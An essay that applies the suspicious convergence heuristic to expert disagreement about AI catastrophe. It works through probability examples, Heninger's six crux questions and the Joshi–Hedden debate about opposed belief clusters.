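# The suspicious convergence heuristic applied to beliefs about AI risk

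## What the heuristic says and which AI questions it is applied to

The suspicious convergence heuristic is a rule of thumb for spotting bias. If a person's answers to several separate questions all favour a conclusion that the person already preferred, bias is a likely explanation. In the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe, each side uses the heuristic against the other. Pessimists think AI is likely to cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. Their critics, who often call them "doomers", complain that every answer they give leads to disaster. Optimists think such a catastrophe is unlikely and favour continued or faster development. Their critics complain that the optimists' answers suit their business interests and their love of technology.

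The name comes from Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), an essay for members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Lewis begins with an invented conversation. Oliver has been arguing that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she is mainly interested in human welfare, and Oliver says that donating to the opera is the best way to promote that too.

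Eleanor is right to be suspicious. There are a great many places to donate, and what makes a donation good for the arts has little to do with what makes it good for human welfare. Preventing malaria, for example, does more for welfare than staging an opera. Lewis grants that things which do well by one standard often do fairly well by another, but it would still be quite a coincidence for the same recipient to be the best by both, and Oliver's lack of surprise at this counts against his case. A more ordinary explanation is that Oliver loves opera, wanted to keep supporting it, and found reasons to do so when Eleanor changed the aim.

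A more modest claim would be less suspicious. Lewis gives the example of a vegan who believes veganism is the best diet for animals, the environment, health and taste. If they instead believed it was best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and somewhat worse for taste, their view would be much less suspicious.

According to the suspicious convergence heuristic, if a person's separate judgements all agree with a conclusion they already favoured, and such agreement would be unlikely without bias, then the agreement is evidence that bias helped produce the judgements.

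The judgements have to be separate, because it is unremarkable for someone to believe both that it rained all night and that the streets are wet. The person also has to have favoured the conclusion beforehand. If Oliver had found opera tedious, Eleanor would have had to look for another explanation for the agreement. The heuristic is about where the judgements came from, not whether they are true, so Oliver could be biased and still be right.

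The philosopher Alex Worsnip describes two ways in which a belief can be convenient in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*. Its truth may serve the person's interests, as when a billionaire becomes convinced that income tax is theft. Or the belief may be comfortable to hold, often because it removes a painful choice. Worsnip imagines a socialist politician with close ties to the unions, who supports trade barriers because they protect his country's workers. Many economists tell him that the barriers keep people in developing countries poor. He decides that these economists are wrong and that free trade would hurt the foreign poor as well, so he never has to choose between the two groups. Worsnip stipulates that people like this are sincere and that their arguments are fairly sophisticated, so a charge of suspicious convergence does not accuse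 them of lying or stupidity.

### Two aims or many questions

Oliver and the socialist politician each hold that one option is best for two different aims. This can be called the two-aims form of suspicious convergence, and most of Lewis's examples have it. For example, a donor who supports animal charities becomes convinced that the far future matters overwhelmingly, then concludes that animal charities are also the best way to help the far future, so the donations don't change.

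In the many-questions form, a person answers a series of questions about how the world works, and all the answers support one conclusion. Jonathan Baron's *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009) quotes an old example from the political scientist Robert Jervis about the dispute over a ban on nuclear tests. People who favoured the ban believed that testing was a serious danger to health, that it would not lead to major improvements in weapons, and that it caused international tension. Opponents usually took the opposite view on all three points. Yet the harm that fallout does to health has no bearing on whether a test improves a warhead. Jervis called this habit "belief overkill". Once people lean towards an option, they bring their other beliefs into line until none of them counts against it. Baron adds the example of capital punishment, where people who think executions inherently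 immoral also tend to think that they do not deter crime, although an execution could be immoral and still deter crime.

Most charges of suspicious convergence about AI risk have the many-questions form, but some have the two-aims form, as when a company says that building AI is both good business and the best route to safety. Lewis did not apply the heuristic to AI. He admitted that he had found no good examples among causes concerned with the far future, and attributed this to either his own bias or a selection effect. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* offered LessWrong itself as an example. The commenter said that the site existed partly because its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to persuade people to fund research on safe AI, and that much of the reasoning there concluded that people should fund it, wherever the reasoning began. The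 commenter did not necessarily disagree with the conclusion, and someone replied that suspicious does not mean wrong.

Jeffrey Heninger made the charge more precise in *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022). He had read a survey in which climate experts who expected severe damage, and who had little confidence in current efforts to prevent it, were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) than their less worried colleagues. He thought this was backwards, because people who think the present plan is failing should be more willing to consider another. He guessed that each expert was answering the specific questions from a general sense of how bad things were, instead of considering them separately.

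Heninger suspected the same of people who work on AI safety. They often sum up their outlook as p(doom), their probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. He thought people should answer the specific questions independently, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then arrive at p(doom). He feared that many start from p(doom) and work backwards. He acknowledged that his evidence was thin, since he had only a "vague impression" that people's answers go together. The few pairs of answers he spot-checked in a large survey of machine learning researchers did not look correlated, though the respondents were not the safety researchers he had in mind.

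### The six questions

Heninger listed nine questions that bear on AI catastrophe. Several of them overlap, and they reduce to six:

1. How soon will AI outperform people at most work? Researchers call a person's answer a "timeline", and a short one leaves less time to prepare.
2. How suddenly will this happen? AI might pass from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within weeks, or the change might take decades. The usual name for this is "takeoff speed".
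3. How hard is it to make AI do what is intended? This is the alignment problem. It includes how hard it is to teach an AI good values, how much harm a slight error in those values would do, and how hard it is to build an AI that accepts correction.
4. Will warnings come in time? If small failures come before catastrophic ones, people have a chance to learn from them.
5. Will governments and companies coordinate? Someone has to design workable rules for AI development, and someone has to enforce them against developers who would rather not comply.
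6. How bad would a failure be? An AI that its makers failed to align might kill everyone, or it might do damage that people can repair.

Any of these questions can be a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's overall view of AI risk. A person whose answers all support the same overall view would give every answer in one of the two columns below.

| Question | Uniformly pessimistic answers | Uniformly optimistic answers |
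|---|---|---|
| How soon? | Within a few years, too soon to prepare | Not for decades, with ample time to prepare |
| How suddenly? | In a leap, over weeks or months | Gradually, over many years |
| How hard to make it do what is intended? | So hard that known methods will fail | An ordinary engineering problem |
| Do warnings come in time? | No, the first serious failure is also the last | Yes, small failures come first and people fix the causes |
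| Do governments and companies coordinate? | No, competitors race and rules arrive too late | Yes, they agree on rules and keep to them |
| How bad is a failure? | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Damage that people can contain |

A person need not accept every answer in a column. Someone could expect AI to overtake human workers within three years and also expect it to be easy to control. Another could think alignment close to hopeless and still trust governments to stop in time. Heninger suggests picking a gloomy or a cheerful answer to each question at random, then trying to write a plausible future that fits the combination. If many such futures are plausible, people who describe only the two extreme ones need to explain why they leave out the others.

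They may have a good explanation. Heninger himself expected some pairs of questions to be connected. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a reply to his LessWrong post that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) ought to go together.

The optimistic column lists the answers that make catastrophe least likely, which are not always the answers an optimist would like. For example, an executive raising money for an AI company has a strong motive to believe that powerful AI will be safe and is coming soon, but "soon" is in the pessimist's column. Anyone judging whether a person's set of answers is suspicious therefore first needs to know which conclusion that person favours.

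*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts to find what drives the "massive divergence" in their views. Its author warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, and that undue alarm could also lead to bad outcomes and missed opportunities.

### When agreement counts in favour of a conclusion

Scientists often treat agreement as a reason for confidence, which can make the heuristic look unreasonable. The best-known case is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of atoms. Elena Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, recounts how Perrin assembled thirteen procedures for finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in one mole (a standard quantity) of a substance. They drew on widely different phenomena and gave similar values. Perrin concluded in 1913 that the existence of molecules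 had a probability "bordering on certainty".

Perrin's thirteen procedures all measured one quantity, which has one correct value. If the procedures all work, their results must agree, and if several were faulty, there would be little reason for their errors to produce the same number. The six questions about AI each have their own answer, so the truth about takeoff speed does not have to match the truth about government coordination.

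Castellani names two conditions that philosophers commonly set for a successful argument of this kind. The starting points must be genuinely different, and the paths from them must be varied and independent. Philosophers still disagree about how to define independence and about how much the agreement itself added to Perrin's case. Accusing someone of suspicious convergence means claiming that their answers fail the independence condition because one preference shaped them all.

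A harder comparison is with what the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called consilience, in which a theory drawn from one class of facts turns out to explain a quite different class. Newton's law of the Sun's attraction explained Kepler's third law of planetary motion, and then the first and second as well. Universal gravitation also explained the precession of the equinoxes, which had seemed unrelated to any of them. Consilience is surprising agreement across separate matters, as in the many-questions form of the heuristic, but Whewell took it as a mark of truth because he thought no accident could produce such a coincidence.

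A surprising convergence needs an explanation, but the surprise does not show which explanation is correct. Whewell concluded that Newton had found a real common cause, while Eleanor attributes Oliver's convergence to his love of the opera. Newton's theory had to fit astronomers' measurements, which his preferences could not change. Preferences can much more easily influence a forecast of how governments will behave around a technology that does not yet exist.

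### Yudkowsky on one-sided debates and Cowen on moods

Two older principles resemble the heuristic, and people sometimes confuse them with it. One is the distinction Yudkowsky (2007) draws in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* between questions of fact and questions of policy. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed shops that could sell banned products, and Yudkowsky remarked that some poor, honest mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. He meant this as a simple prediction, which people should be able to accept while still supporting the shops, and he was surprised when people took it as an argument for regulation.

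*Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* argues that the evidence on a question of simple fact can properly fall on one side, as it does on whether life on Earth arose by natural selection. But a complex action has many consequences, and there is no reason for all of them to be good or all of them bad. A policy can still be clearly better on balance, and Yudkowsky also warns against compromising between whichever two positions get the most attention.

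A pessimist might use Yudkowsky's point about facts as a defence, because the six questions are factual. But that answers only part of the charge. Yudkowsky accepts that the evidence on a single question can be one-sided, whereas the heuristic concerns the answers to several questions that all favour the same side. His complaint about policy applies more directly to someone who sees no downside to halting AI development, or none to speeding it up.

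*The fallacy of mood affiliation* (2011), by the economist Tyler Cowen, comes closer to the many-questions form. Cowen describes people who first choose a mood or attitude and then find "the disparate views which match to that mood". In arguments about economic growth, the mood is often plain optimism or pessimism, and "ought-to-be-independent views" follow from it. One of his examples is a person who sees that air and water have become cleaner overall and, feeling an urgent need to counter anything pessimistic, plays down well-grounded accounts of particular environmental problems.

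Cowen diagnoses a particular bias, while the heuristic only identifies a pattern, which different kinds of bias could produce. The difference matters for AI risk, where Heninger thought the pattern felt less like an emotional response because people on both sides have detailed arguments for the futures they expect. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib in 2019, doubted the diagnosis even in Cowen's own cases. He objected that people do not usually choose their moods, and that in three of Cowen's four examples they seem instead to have reached a conclusion, perhaps on strong evidence, and then dismissed whatever counted against it.

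## How surprising one-sided agreement is

Agreement among a person's conclusions is suspicious only if it would seldom happen without bias, so anyone who alleges suspicious convergence needs some estimate of how often an unbiased person's conclusions would agree in the same way. The estimate works differently for Oliver, who thinks one donation is best for two aims, than for someone who gives the pessimistic answer to six questions about AI.

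### The best option on two scales

*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* pictures Oliver's claim as a scatterplot in which every possible recipient of a donation is a dot. Recipients that do more for the arts are further right, and those that do more for human welfare are higher up.

If the two scales are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, and the best recipient for the arts could be anywhere on the welfare scale. Lewis calls this no convergence. In strong convergence, the dots lie on a straight line, so whatever is best for the arts is also best for welfare. Most pairs of scales are somewhere in between, and their dots form a slanting ellipse. Lewis calls this weak convergence and gives the example of physical fitness, where people who run fast also tend to throw far, but there are many exceptions.

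With weak convergence, learning that the opera is best for the arts makes it more likely to be best for welfare, but the probability usually stays low. One reason is that there may be trade-offs at the extreme. In the general population, good runners also tend to be good throwers. But elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other, so the best runners among them may not be the best throwers.

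The other reason is chance, which applies even without trade-offs. Lewis's earlier essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014) explains it with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. If only ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (a standard deviation measures how spread out scores are), probably none of them is exceptionally conscientious. About 500 people are three standard deviations above average, and around eleven of those should also be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Those eleven will be richer than a typical member of the cleverest ten. Intelligence always helps in this model, yet the richest person is probably not one of the most intelligent. On the scatterplot, the ellipse has a rounded end, so the dot furthest to the right is usually not the highest.

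In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the writer Gwern calculates how often one option wins on both scales, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If the correlation between the scales is 0.25, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, the winner on one scale also wins on the other 58% of the time with two options, 18% with ten, and 11% with twenty. For one option to win on both scales half the time, the correlation has to be about 0.78 with ten options and 0.91 with a hundred.

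Agreement is therefore less surprising when there are fewer options. Lewis points out that if the only choices were giving to the opera and punching people in the face, giving to the opera would come top by many standards. Similarly, "the arts" coming top by two standards among four broad causes would be less surprising than one opera house doing so among thousands of charities. Lewis adds that one option is more likely to come top by both standards when a few options are far ahead of all the others.

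The same picture shows why weaker claims are not suspicious. With a hundred options and a correlation of 0.5, the option that scores highest on the first scale will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that scale. On average, it will be about 1.25 above average on the second, which is better than nearly nine-tenths of the options. So Oliver could reasonably expect the best donation for the arts to be pretty good for human welfare. If he knew nothing else about what helps people, he could even treat it as his best guess at the best donation for welfare. But he does know other things, and he could look directly for what improves welfare. Lewis compares this to picking a relay team, where it makes more sense to test how fast people run than how far they throw.

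### Six answers that agree

The six questions about AI do not rank options, so the many-questions form needs a different calculation. The simplest one assumes that each question has one pessimistic and one optimistic answer, with evenly balanced evidence for the two. It also assumes that the questions are independent, meaning that once the direct evidence is taken into account, learning the answer to one question gives no reason to change one's view of another.

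Under these assumptions, an unbiased person's answers are like six tosses of a coin. Only one of the 64 possible sequences is pessimistic throughout, so the chance of six pessimistic answers is 1 in 64. The chance of six optimistic answers is the same. 78% of unbiased people would have at least two answers on each side.

Heninger expects the future of AI to be mixed in this way, and gives the pandemic as an example. Designing a good vaccine took only two days, much faster than he expected, but public health agencies were also more willing than he expected to put political considerations first.

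Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people already favour the pessimistic conclusion and reason from it, and that 60% of them, or 120 people, give six pessimistic answers. The other 800 are unbiased, and one in 64 of them, or 12.5 on average, gives the same six answers. Biased people therefore make up about 91% of those with six pessimistic answers (120 of 132.5), but only 20% of the whole population.

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Here, six pessimistic answers have a probability of 60% under bias and 1.6% without it, so the ratio is about 38.

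The 20% and the 60% are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. If only 5% of people were biased, a person with six pessimistic answers would still be 67% likely to be one of them. If the biased people gave six pessimistic answers only 20% of the time, the probability would be 76%.

The agreement that matters here is among the answers themselves. Their agreement with the person's overall view proves little, because anyone who honestly reached six pessimistic answers would become a pessimist. A commenter on *Political Debiasing and the Political Bias Test*, a post about a quiz that compares people's politics with their factual beliefs, similarly objected that people base their politics on the facts they believe, so a match between the two need not indicate bias.

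### When the evidence favours one side

The most important assumption is that the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose instead that it favours the pessimistic answer to every question, so that an unbiased person has an 80% chance of giving that answer each time. (The chance is below 100% because people read different things and make honest mistakes.) The probability of an unbiased person giving six pessimistic answers is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. About 210 of the 800 unbiased people would therefore give six pessimistic answers, as would the 120 biased people, so the chance that a person with six pessimistic answers is biased falls from 91% to 36%.

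| Chance that an unbiased person gives the pessimistic answer to each question | Unbiased people with six pessimistic answers, out of 800 | Chance that someone with six pessimistic answers is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 91% |
| 60% | 37 | 76% |
| 70% | 94 | 56% |
| 80% | 210 | 36% |
| 90% | 425 | 22% |

The table assumes that 120 biased people give six pessimistic answers in every row. That number is probably too low for the bottom rows, since people who favour a conclusion will find it easier to defend when the evidence supports it. But even if all 200 biased people gave six pessimistic answers, the figure in the 80% row would only rise to 49%.

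The heuristic works well when the evidence on each question is fairly balanced, but much less well when it strongly favors one answer. A doctor may believe that smoking causes cancer, damages the heart, is hard to give up and wastes money. These beliefs all count against smoking, but nobody suspects the doctor of bias, because the evidence for each is so strong.

People in the AI debate often disagree about whether the questions are close. A pessimist who thinks the evidence favours pessimism at 80% on each question will not find it very surprising when someone gives six pessimistic answers. On that assumption, an unbiased person would give six optimistic answers only about once in 16,000 times, so the pessimist will conclude that optimists who do so are almost certainly biased. An optimist who thinks the evidence leans equally far the other way can use the same arithmetic to conclude that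 the pessimists are the biased ones. Each conclusion about bias depends on the view of the evidence that the person started with.

Heninger takes the amount of disagreement about the questions as a reason to think they are fairly close. This is some evidence, but people also disagree about questions that have a clear answer, such as whether life on Earth evolved. To show that a particular pessimist's one-sided answers are surprising, a critic has to do more than count them and show, from the arguments about takeoff speed, alignment and so on, that a reasonable person could easily have answered several of the questions the other way.

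The count also depends on how one divides up the subject. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger's post answered all nine of his original questions, and three of the answers are optimistic at first sight. The commenter did not expect it to be hard to teach an AI a set of values, thought small failures would come before catastrophic ones, and thought it relatively easy to design good rules for AI development. But they also leaned towards short timelines and a fast takeoff, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves the alignment problem.

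Merging the nine questions into six removes all three optimistic answers. The commenter thought that teaching values was beside the point, because an AI that accepts correction would still be hard to build. They expected small failures to come first but not to change enough minds, and good rules to be hard to enforce. The commenter is therefore pessimistic about alignment, warnings and coordination, and was already pessimistic on the other three questions. A critic who wanted to make the agreement look more impressive could split the six questions into twelve. If those twelve were independent and balanced, the chance of twelve pessimistic answers would be 1 in 4,096. But questions made by splitting others are rarely independent, and an unbiased person's answers to linked questions will fall on the same side more often than this calculation implies.

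### How confident the answers are

Treating views as coin tosses is also artificial because real views are degrees of confidence. When the evidence on a question is evenly balanced, an unbiased person should put the chances at about fifty-fifty rather than pick a side. Two people whose answers all lean the same way can have very different levels of confidence in them.

Suppose Anna gives each of the six pessimistic answers a probability of 55%, and Ben gives each of them 95%. On a questionnaire, both would choose the pessimistic answer to every question. But if the questions are independent, Anna thinks there is less than a 3% chance that all six pessimistic answers are correct, while Ben thinks there is a 74% chance. Anna expects the optimists to be right about two or three of the questions.

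Ben's view is much more surprising than Anna's. Suppose unbiased people's probabilities on each question are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Half will be above 50% on any one question, so the chance of being above 50% on all six is 1 in 64, as before. Only a tenth will be above 90% on any one question, so the chance of being above 90% on all six is 1 in a million. The even spread is another invented assumption, but any spread in which high confidence is uncommon will give a similar result.

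We should also expect confidence to vary from question to question, because the questions involve very different kinds of evidence. A forecaster can extend past trends in what AI systems can do to estimate how soon they will outperform people, while a forecast of whether governments will coordinate depends on future elections and on leaders who have not yet taken office. Someone who is equally sure of both forecasts may be relying on something other than the evidence for each.

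The many-questions form therefore resembles the two-aims form. Lewis's vegan became more believable by admitting that the diet is somewhat less tasty. A pessimist likewise becomes more believable by saying "I'm nearly certain that alignment is hard, but I have little idea how suddenly AI will improve", as does an optimist who admits that governments may well fail to coordinate.

Data on how confident people are across all six questions would help. Heninger mentions a graph shared on Twitter of people's answers to two questions related to AI catastrophe. It seemed to show two clusters, which might mean that most people's p(doom) is close to either 0 or 1. But the graph came with a warning that it was out of date and full of "huge outrageous errors", and he did not think it was strong evidence even if it was accurate.

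### Why a biased person may still be right

In the balanced example, a person with six pessimistic answers is 91% likely to be biased, but that doesn't mean they are 91% likely to be wrong. The calculation used only the proportion of biased people and how often biased and unbiased people give such answers, so the result would be 91% whether or not AI was going to cause a catastrophe.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how suspicious agreement affects a conclusion. In one example, a Roman pot dug up in Britain is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it gives the wrong result 30% of the time, so archaeologists repeat the test. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves. These pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made, and half of them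 are British.

At first, each positive result makes a British origin more likely. After five positives in a row, the probability reaches about 95%. Then it starts to fall, because an ordinary British pot should have failed the test by now, which makes it increasingly likely that the maker added the element. After twenty positives the probability is down to about 62%, and it eventually returns to 50%.

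Once the archaeologists are sure that the maker added the element, the test is no evidence of where the pot came from, so the probability returns to its starting value and does not fall below 50%. They would be wrong to conclude that the pot was Italian.

Someone who would give six pessimistic answers regardless of the evidence is like one of these pots. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the pessimists are right, and would raise this to 60% if she heard six pessimistic answers from someone she knew to be unbiased and well informed. If she is 91% sure that the speaker is biased, and thinks a biased speaker's answers carry no information, she should end up at about 33%. Her suspicion removes most of the increase, but gives her no reason to go below 30%.

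Gunn and colleagues also consider cases where the failure is correlated with the truth. If 80% of the pots with the added element were British, the probability would settle at 80% instead of 50%. Similarly, if people tend to become biased towards pessimism in worlds where AI is dangerous, perhaps because early signs of danger alarm them, then learning that someone has that bias is weak evidence for pessimism. If fear of new technology produces the bias equally often in safe and dangerous worlds, the bias isn't evidence either way. And if the added element only made the test less accurate, without making it useless, enough positive results would eventually raise the probability towards certainty again. Likewise, a biased person who would still change their mind in response to overwhelming evidence can be worth listening to.

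The same distinction appears in a Talmudic rule that Gunn and colleagues cite. Under the rule, the Sanhedrin, a Jewish court that had 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. Gunn and colleagues apply their model to witnesses in police identity parades, and assume that a badly run parade makes witnesses pick out the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of parades are badly run and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. With 23 of them, the probability of guilt is barely above the initial 50%, which is a good reason not to execute someone but is not evidence of innocence.

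Worsnip treats the convenience of a belief as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how someone formed the belief or who holds it, rather than direct evidence about its subject. He says a billionaire's belief that income tax is theft is suspicious, but not because it seems false. He treats it as a separate question whether people who realise that their beliefs are suspiciously convenient should become less confident in them. He thinks they usually should, though some philosophers disagree. For the billionaire, that would mean being less sure that income tax is theft, but not concluding that the tax is just.

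## What two opposed camps imply about who is right

The calculations so far concerned one person's answers, but the AI debate has two camps. Several philosophers think that when opinion divides into opposed camps, each side has a reason to doubt itself. They developed this argument about American party politics.

### Why neither party is likely to be right about everything

Michael Huemer's *Why People Are Irrational about Politics* (2016) notes that people who think affirmative action is just tend to think abortion is permissible, though the two issues have no logical connection. If both beliefs are true, some people might hold both because they are intelligent or well informed and so tend to get things right, but Huemer replies that this would explain only one cluster of opinion. People who are bad at finding the truth should have beliefs unrelated to it, and so be scattered across every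 combination of views. Instead, a great many people hold the opposite belief on both issues, and Huemer finds it implausible that anyone is "in general drawn toward falsity".

Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), works the argument out in more detail. It has four premises:

1. People's opinions on many unrelated issues fall into two opposed clusters.
2. If one cluster is right about every issue that divides them, the other is wrong about every one.
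3. Ignorance does not make people wrong about everything. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions gets about half of them right, so a group that is always wrong must be "anti-reliable", which is different from being unreliable.
4. It is hard to find a realistic way of forming beliefs that would make a large group anti-reliable on many unrelated issues.

Joshi concludes that probably neither cluster is right throughout, and that something other than the truth holds each of them together.

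The evidence for the first premise comes from Simon Cullen, who surveyed 406 people online about nine issues. Those who called illegal immigration a serious problem tended to oppose stricter gun control, and those who wanted a higher minimum wage tended to think that the police unfairly target African Americans. The second correlation was 0.44, slightly stronger than the usual correlation between height and weight among male students.

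Joshi supports the third premise by imagining that the general public takes a difficult multiple-choice physics exam. The physicists would give similar answers because most of their answers would be right. Everyone else would be guessing, so their answers would vary. If a second large group gave matching answers that were the opposite of the physicists' on every question, an examiner would want an explanation.

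A single mistake can sometimes explain why someone is wrong about many things. An engineer planning a moon landing who thinks gravity there is 2.62 m/s² instead of 1.62 will get many calculations wrong because of that one error. Libertarians could likewise be wrong about healthcare, unemployment insurance and housing because they are wrong about what the state may do, so Joshi's argument does not apply to them. He looks for a single principle of this kind behind each of the main American parties and does not find one. Concern for the worst-off, for example, does not settle whether to raise the minimum wage, because economists disagree about whether that helps the poor. And if it took five separate principles to explain a party's positions, we would still need to explain how the other party came to be wrong about all five.

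Joshi allows that one side could be unlucky, or have several biases that all happen to mislead it. But he thinks it more plausible that neither side is right about everything, and he thinks partisans who disagree should explain the other side's errors.

### Whether AI risk has two such camps

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some evidence that experts on AI are divided in a similar way. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, and the 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be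 concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

These clusters of beliefs don't show that people form clusters too, which Joshi's argument requires. Two beliefs can be correlated even if nearly everyone holds a view somewhere in the middle, just as height and weight are correlated although most people are near the average for both. Field worked from correlations and did not count the people who held a whole set of beliefs. None of the survey's nine statements concerns takeoff speed, warnings or government coordination, so the survey supports the existence of two camps on about half of the six questions.

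If the camps do extend to all six questions about AI, Joshi's fourth premise is much weaker than it was for politics. No obvious temperament would make someone wrong about guns, abortion and the minimum wage all at once, because the wrong answers have nothing in common. But each of the six questions has a gloomy answer and a cheerful one. If the cheerful answers are all true, a person who is gloomy by temperament will be wrong six times, without being drawn to falsehood itself. The same goes for a cheerful person if the gloomy answers are all true.

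Joshi considers a political version of this. Some psychologists think that conservatives have more "negativity bias" than liberals, meaning that they give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Joshi argues that this would not show which side is mistaken, because a strong negativity bias is useful in a dangerous world and wasteful in a safe one. One would first have to know how dangerous the world is, which is what the two AI camps disagree about. One camp could therefore be right about everything, but only by luck if its members hold their views because of temperament.

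### When two questions are unrelated

The argument also needs the questions to be unrelated, which Joshi and Huemer define differently. For Joshi, two issues are unrelated if a position on one does not commit a person to any particular position on the other. Huemer calls two beliefs unrelated if the truth of either would not be evidence for or against the other.

Takeoff speed and warnings show why the difference between Joshi's and Huemer's definitions matters. Someone who expects AI to leap far beyond human ability within weeks can still expect timely warnings, because weaker systems might cause serious accidents years before the leap. The two questions are therefore unrelated by Joshi's definition. But they are related by Huemer's, because a sudden leap is evidence against timely warnings, since it would leave people less time to notice small failures and fix the causes. Huemer's definition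 is the better test here because Joshi's would count almost any two of the six questions as unrelated, which would make one-sided answers seem more suspicious than they are.

In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden also rejects Joshi's definition, because two issues can be connected even if a position on one does not fully commit a person to a position on the other. He finds a subtler fault in Huemer's. The direct evidence about how hard alignment is comes mainly from work on AI systems, while the direct evidence about whether governments will coordinate comes mainly from the history of treaties and regulation. Suppose neither body of evidence bears on the other question, but you know that opinion has split into two camps and have reason to think that one of them is right about everything. If you learned that alignment is hard, you would conclude that the pessimists are right, and therefore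 that governments will fail to coordinate. One answer would be evidence for the other only because the same camp holds both.

Hedden repairs the definition by calling two beliefs unrelated if they are probabilistically independent given only the direct evidence, excluding higher-order evidence about who holds which views. The coin-toss calculation for the six questions assumed this kind of independence. In the example, alignment and coordination are still unrelated under this definition, while takeoff speed and warnings are still related.

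Hedden acknowledges that the repair has its own difficulty. He and the philosopher Kevin Dorst have argued elsewhere that nobody can divide evidence neatly into these two kinds. A survey of when researchers expect AI to outperform people is evidence about what researchers believe, but a reader without technical training may have little other evidence about when that will happen.

### How a cluster can form around the truth

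Hedden disagrees with Huemer and Joshi mainly about what the clusters imply. His model resembles the one behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains why large groups of slightly reliable voters tend to reach correct verdicts. In Hedden's model, a large population answers a set of independent yes-or-no questions. Some people think for themselves. Each has the same chance, above 50%, of getting any answer right, and one person's mistakes do not make another's more likely. Everyone else picks one of these independent thinkers at random as an opinion leader and copies all of that leader's answers. The leaders are no more reliable than the other independent thinkers.

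Suppose 10,000 people independently answer the six questions about AI, and each person has a 60% chance of getting any given question right. About 467 of them will get all six right, which makes them the largest group with identical answers. About 311 will be wrong only about takeoff speed, for example, and about 41 will be wrong about everything. Most people will get some questions right and others wrong, but they will be spread over 62 different combinations of answers.

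A second cluster appears when many people copy a leader who made mistakes. The leader is right 60% of the time, so on average the followers are too, which means they are not anti-reliable. They look worse than that because people describe political camps by what they disagree about. American liberals and conservatives both think slavery should be illegal, and presumably that the United States should not launch a nuclear strike on Britain, but nobody thinks of these issues as defining a party.

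For AI, this part of the reply works only if the six questions come from a longer list. A leader who is right 60% of the time will be wrong on about six of fifteen questions. If those six became the famous ones, the leader's followers would seem to be wrong about everything. If there had been only six questions, such a leader would have a 0.4% chance of getting them all wrong. Heninger chose his questions because they bear on catastrophe, but there has probably been some selection, since few people would list a question on which everyone agreed.

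Hedden concludes that people who find themselves in a cluster should become more confident that they are right about everything. With ten questions and 60% reliability, the chance that any one person is right on all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.006. But if there are two clusters, one of which formed around the truth, then someone in the core of either cluster has a chance of about 0.5. (The core is the group that gives the cluster's most common set of answers.)

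This also answers the historian Hyrum Lewis and the political scientist Verlan Lewis, who argue that neither party has a monopoly on truth because no principle unites either party's positions. Hedden agrees that a given individual is unlikely to get everything right when the questions are unrelated, but he denies that the same is true of clusters.

### An even chance of being wrong about everything

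In Hedden's model, people who have no evidence about which cluster formed around the truth should match their confidence in an answer to the share of clusters that give it. With two opposed clusters, that confidence is about 0.5, which may be less welcome to pessimists and optimists than Hedden's conclusion.

The table shows what happens when a person who is right 60% of the time learns that they are in the core of one of two clusters that disagree on all six questions.

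| Chance of being | Before learning of the clusters | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a question where the clusters agree | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| Right on any one of the six disputed questions | 60% | About 50% |
| Right on all six | 5% | About 50% |
| Wrong on all six | 0.4% | About 50% |

The six answers are now either all right or all wrong, so the chance of being right on all of them can rise a lot even as confidence in each one falls. Ben, who gave each pessimistic answer a probability of 95%, would have to become much less confident. An equally confident optimist would have to lower their confidence by the same amount, and the two would then agree.

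On any single question, Joshi's advice is much the same. He thinks confident partisans should become less confident or look for the evidence that the other side has been reading. He does not think they should pick four or five beliefs to switch, which would be guesswork. The dispute is about the whole set of questions. Joshi thinks it unlikely that either camp is right about everything, whereas in Hedden's two-cluster case one of them almost certainly is. If someone's forecast of catastrophe needs all six pessimistic answers to be right, the chance that they all are is remote on Joshi's view and even in Hedden's case.

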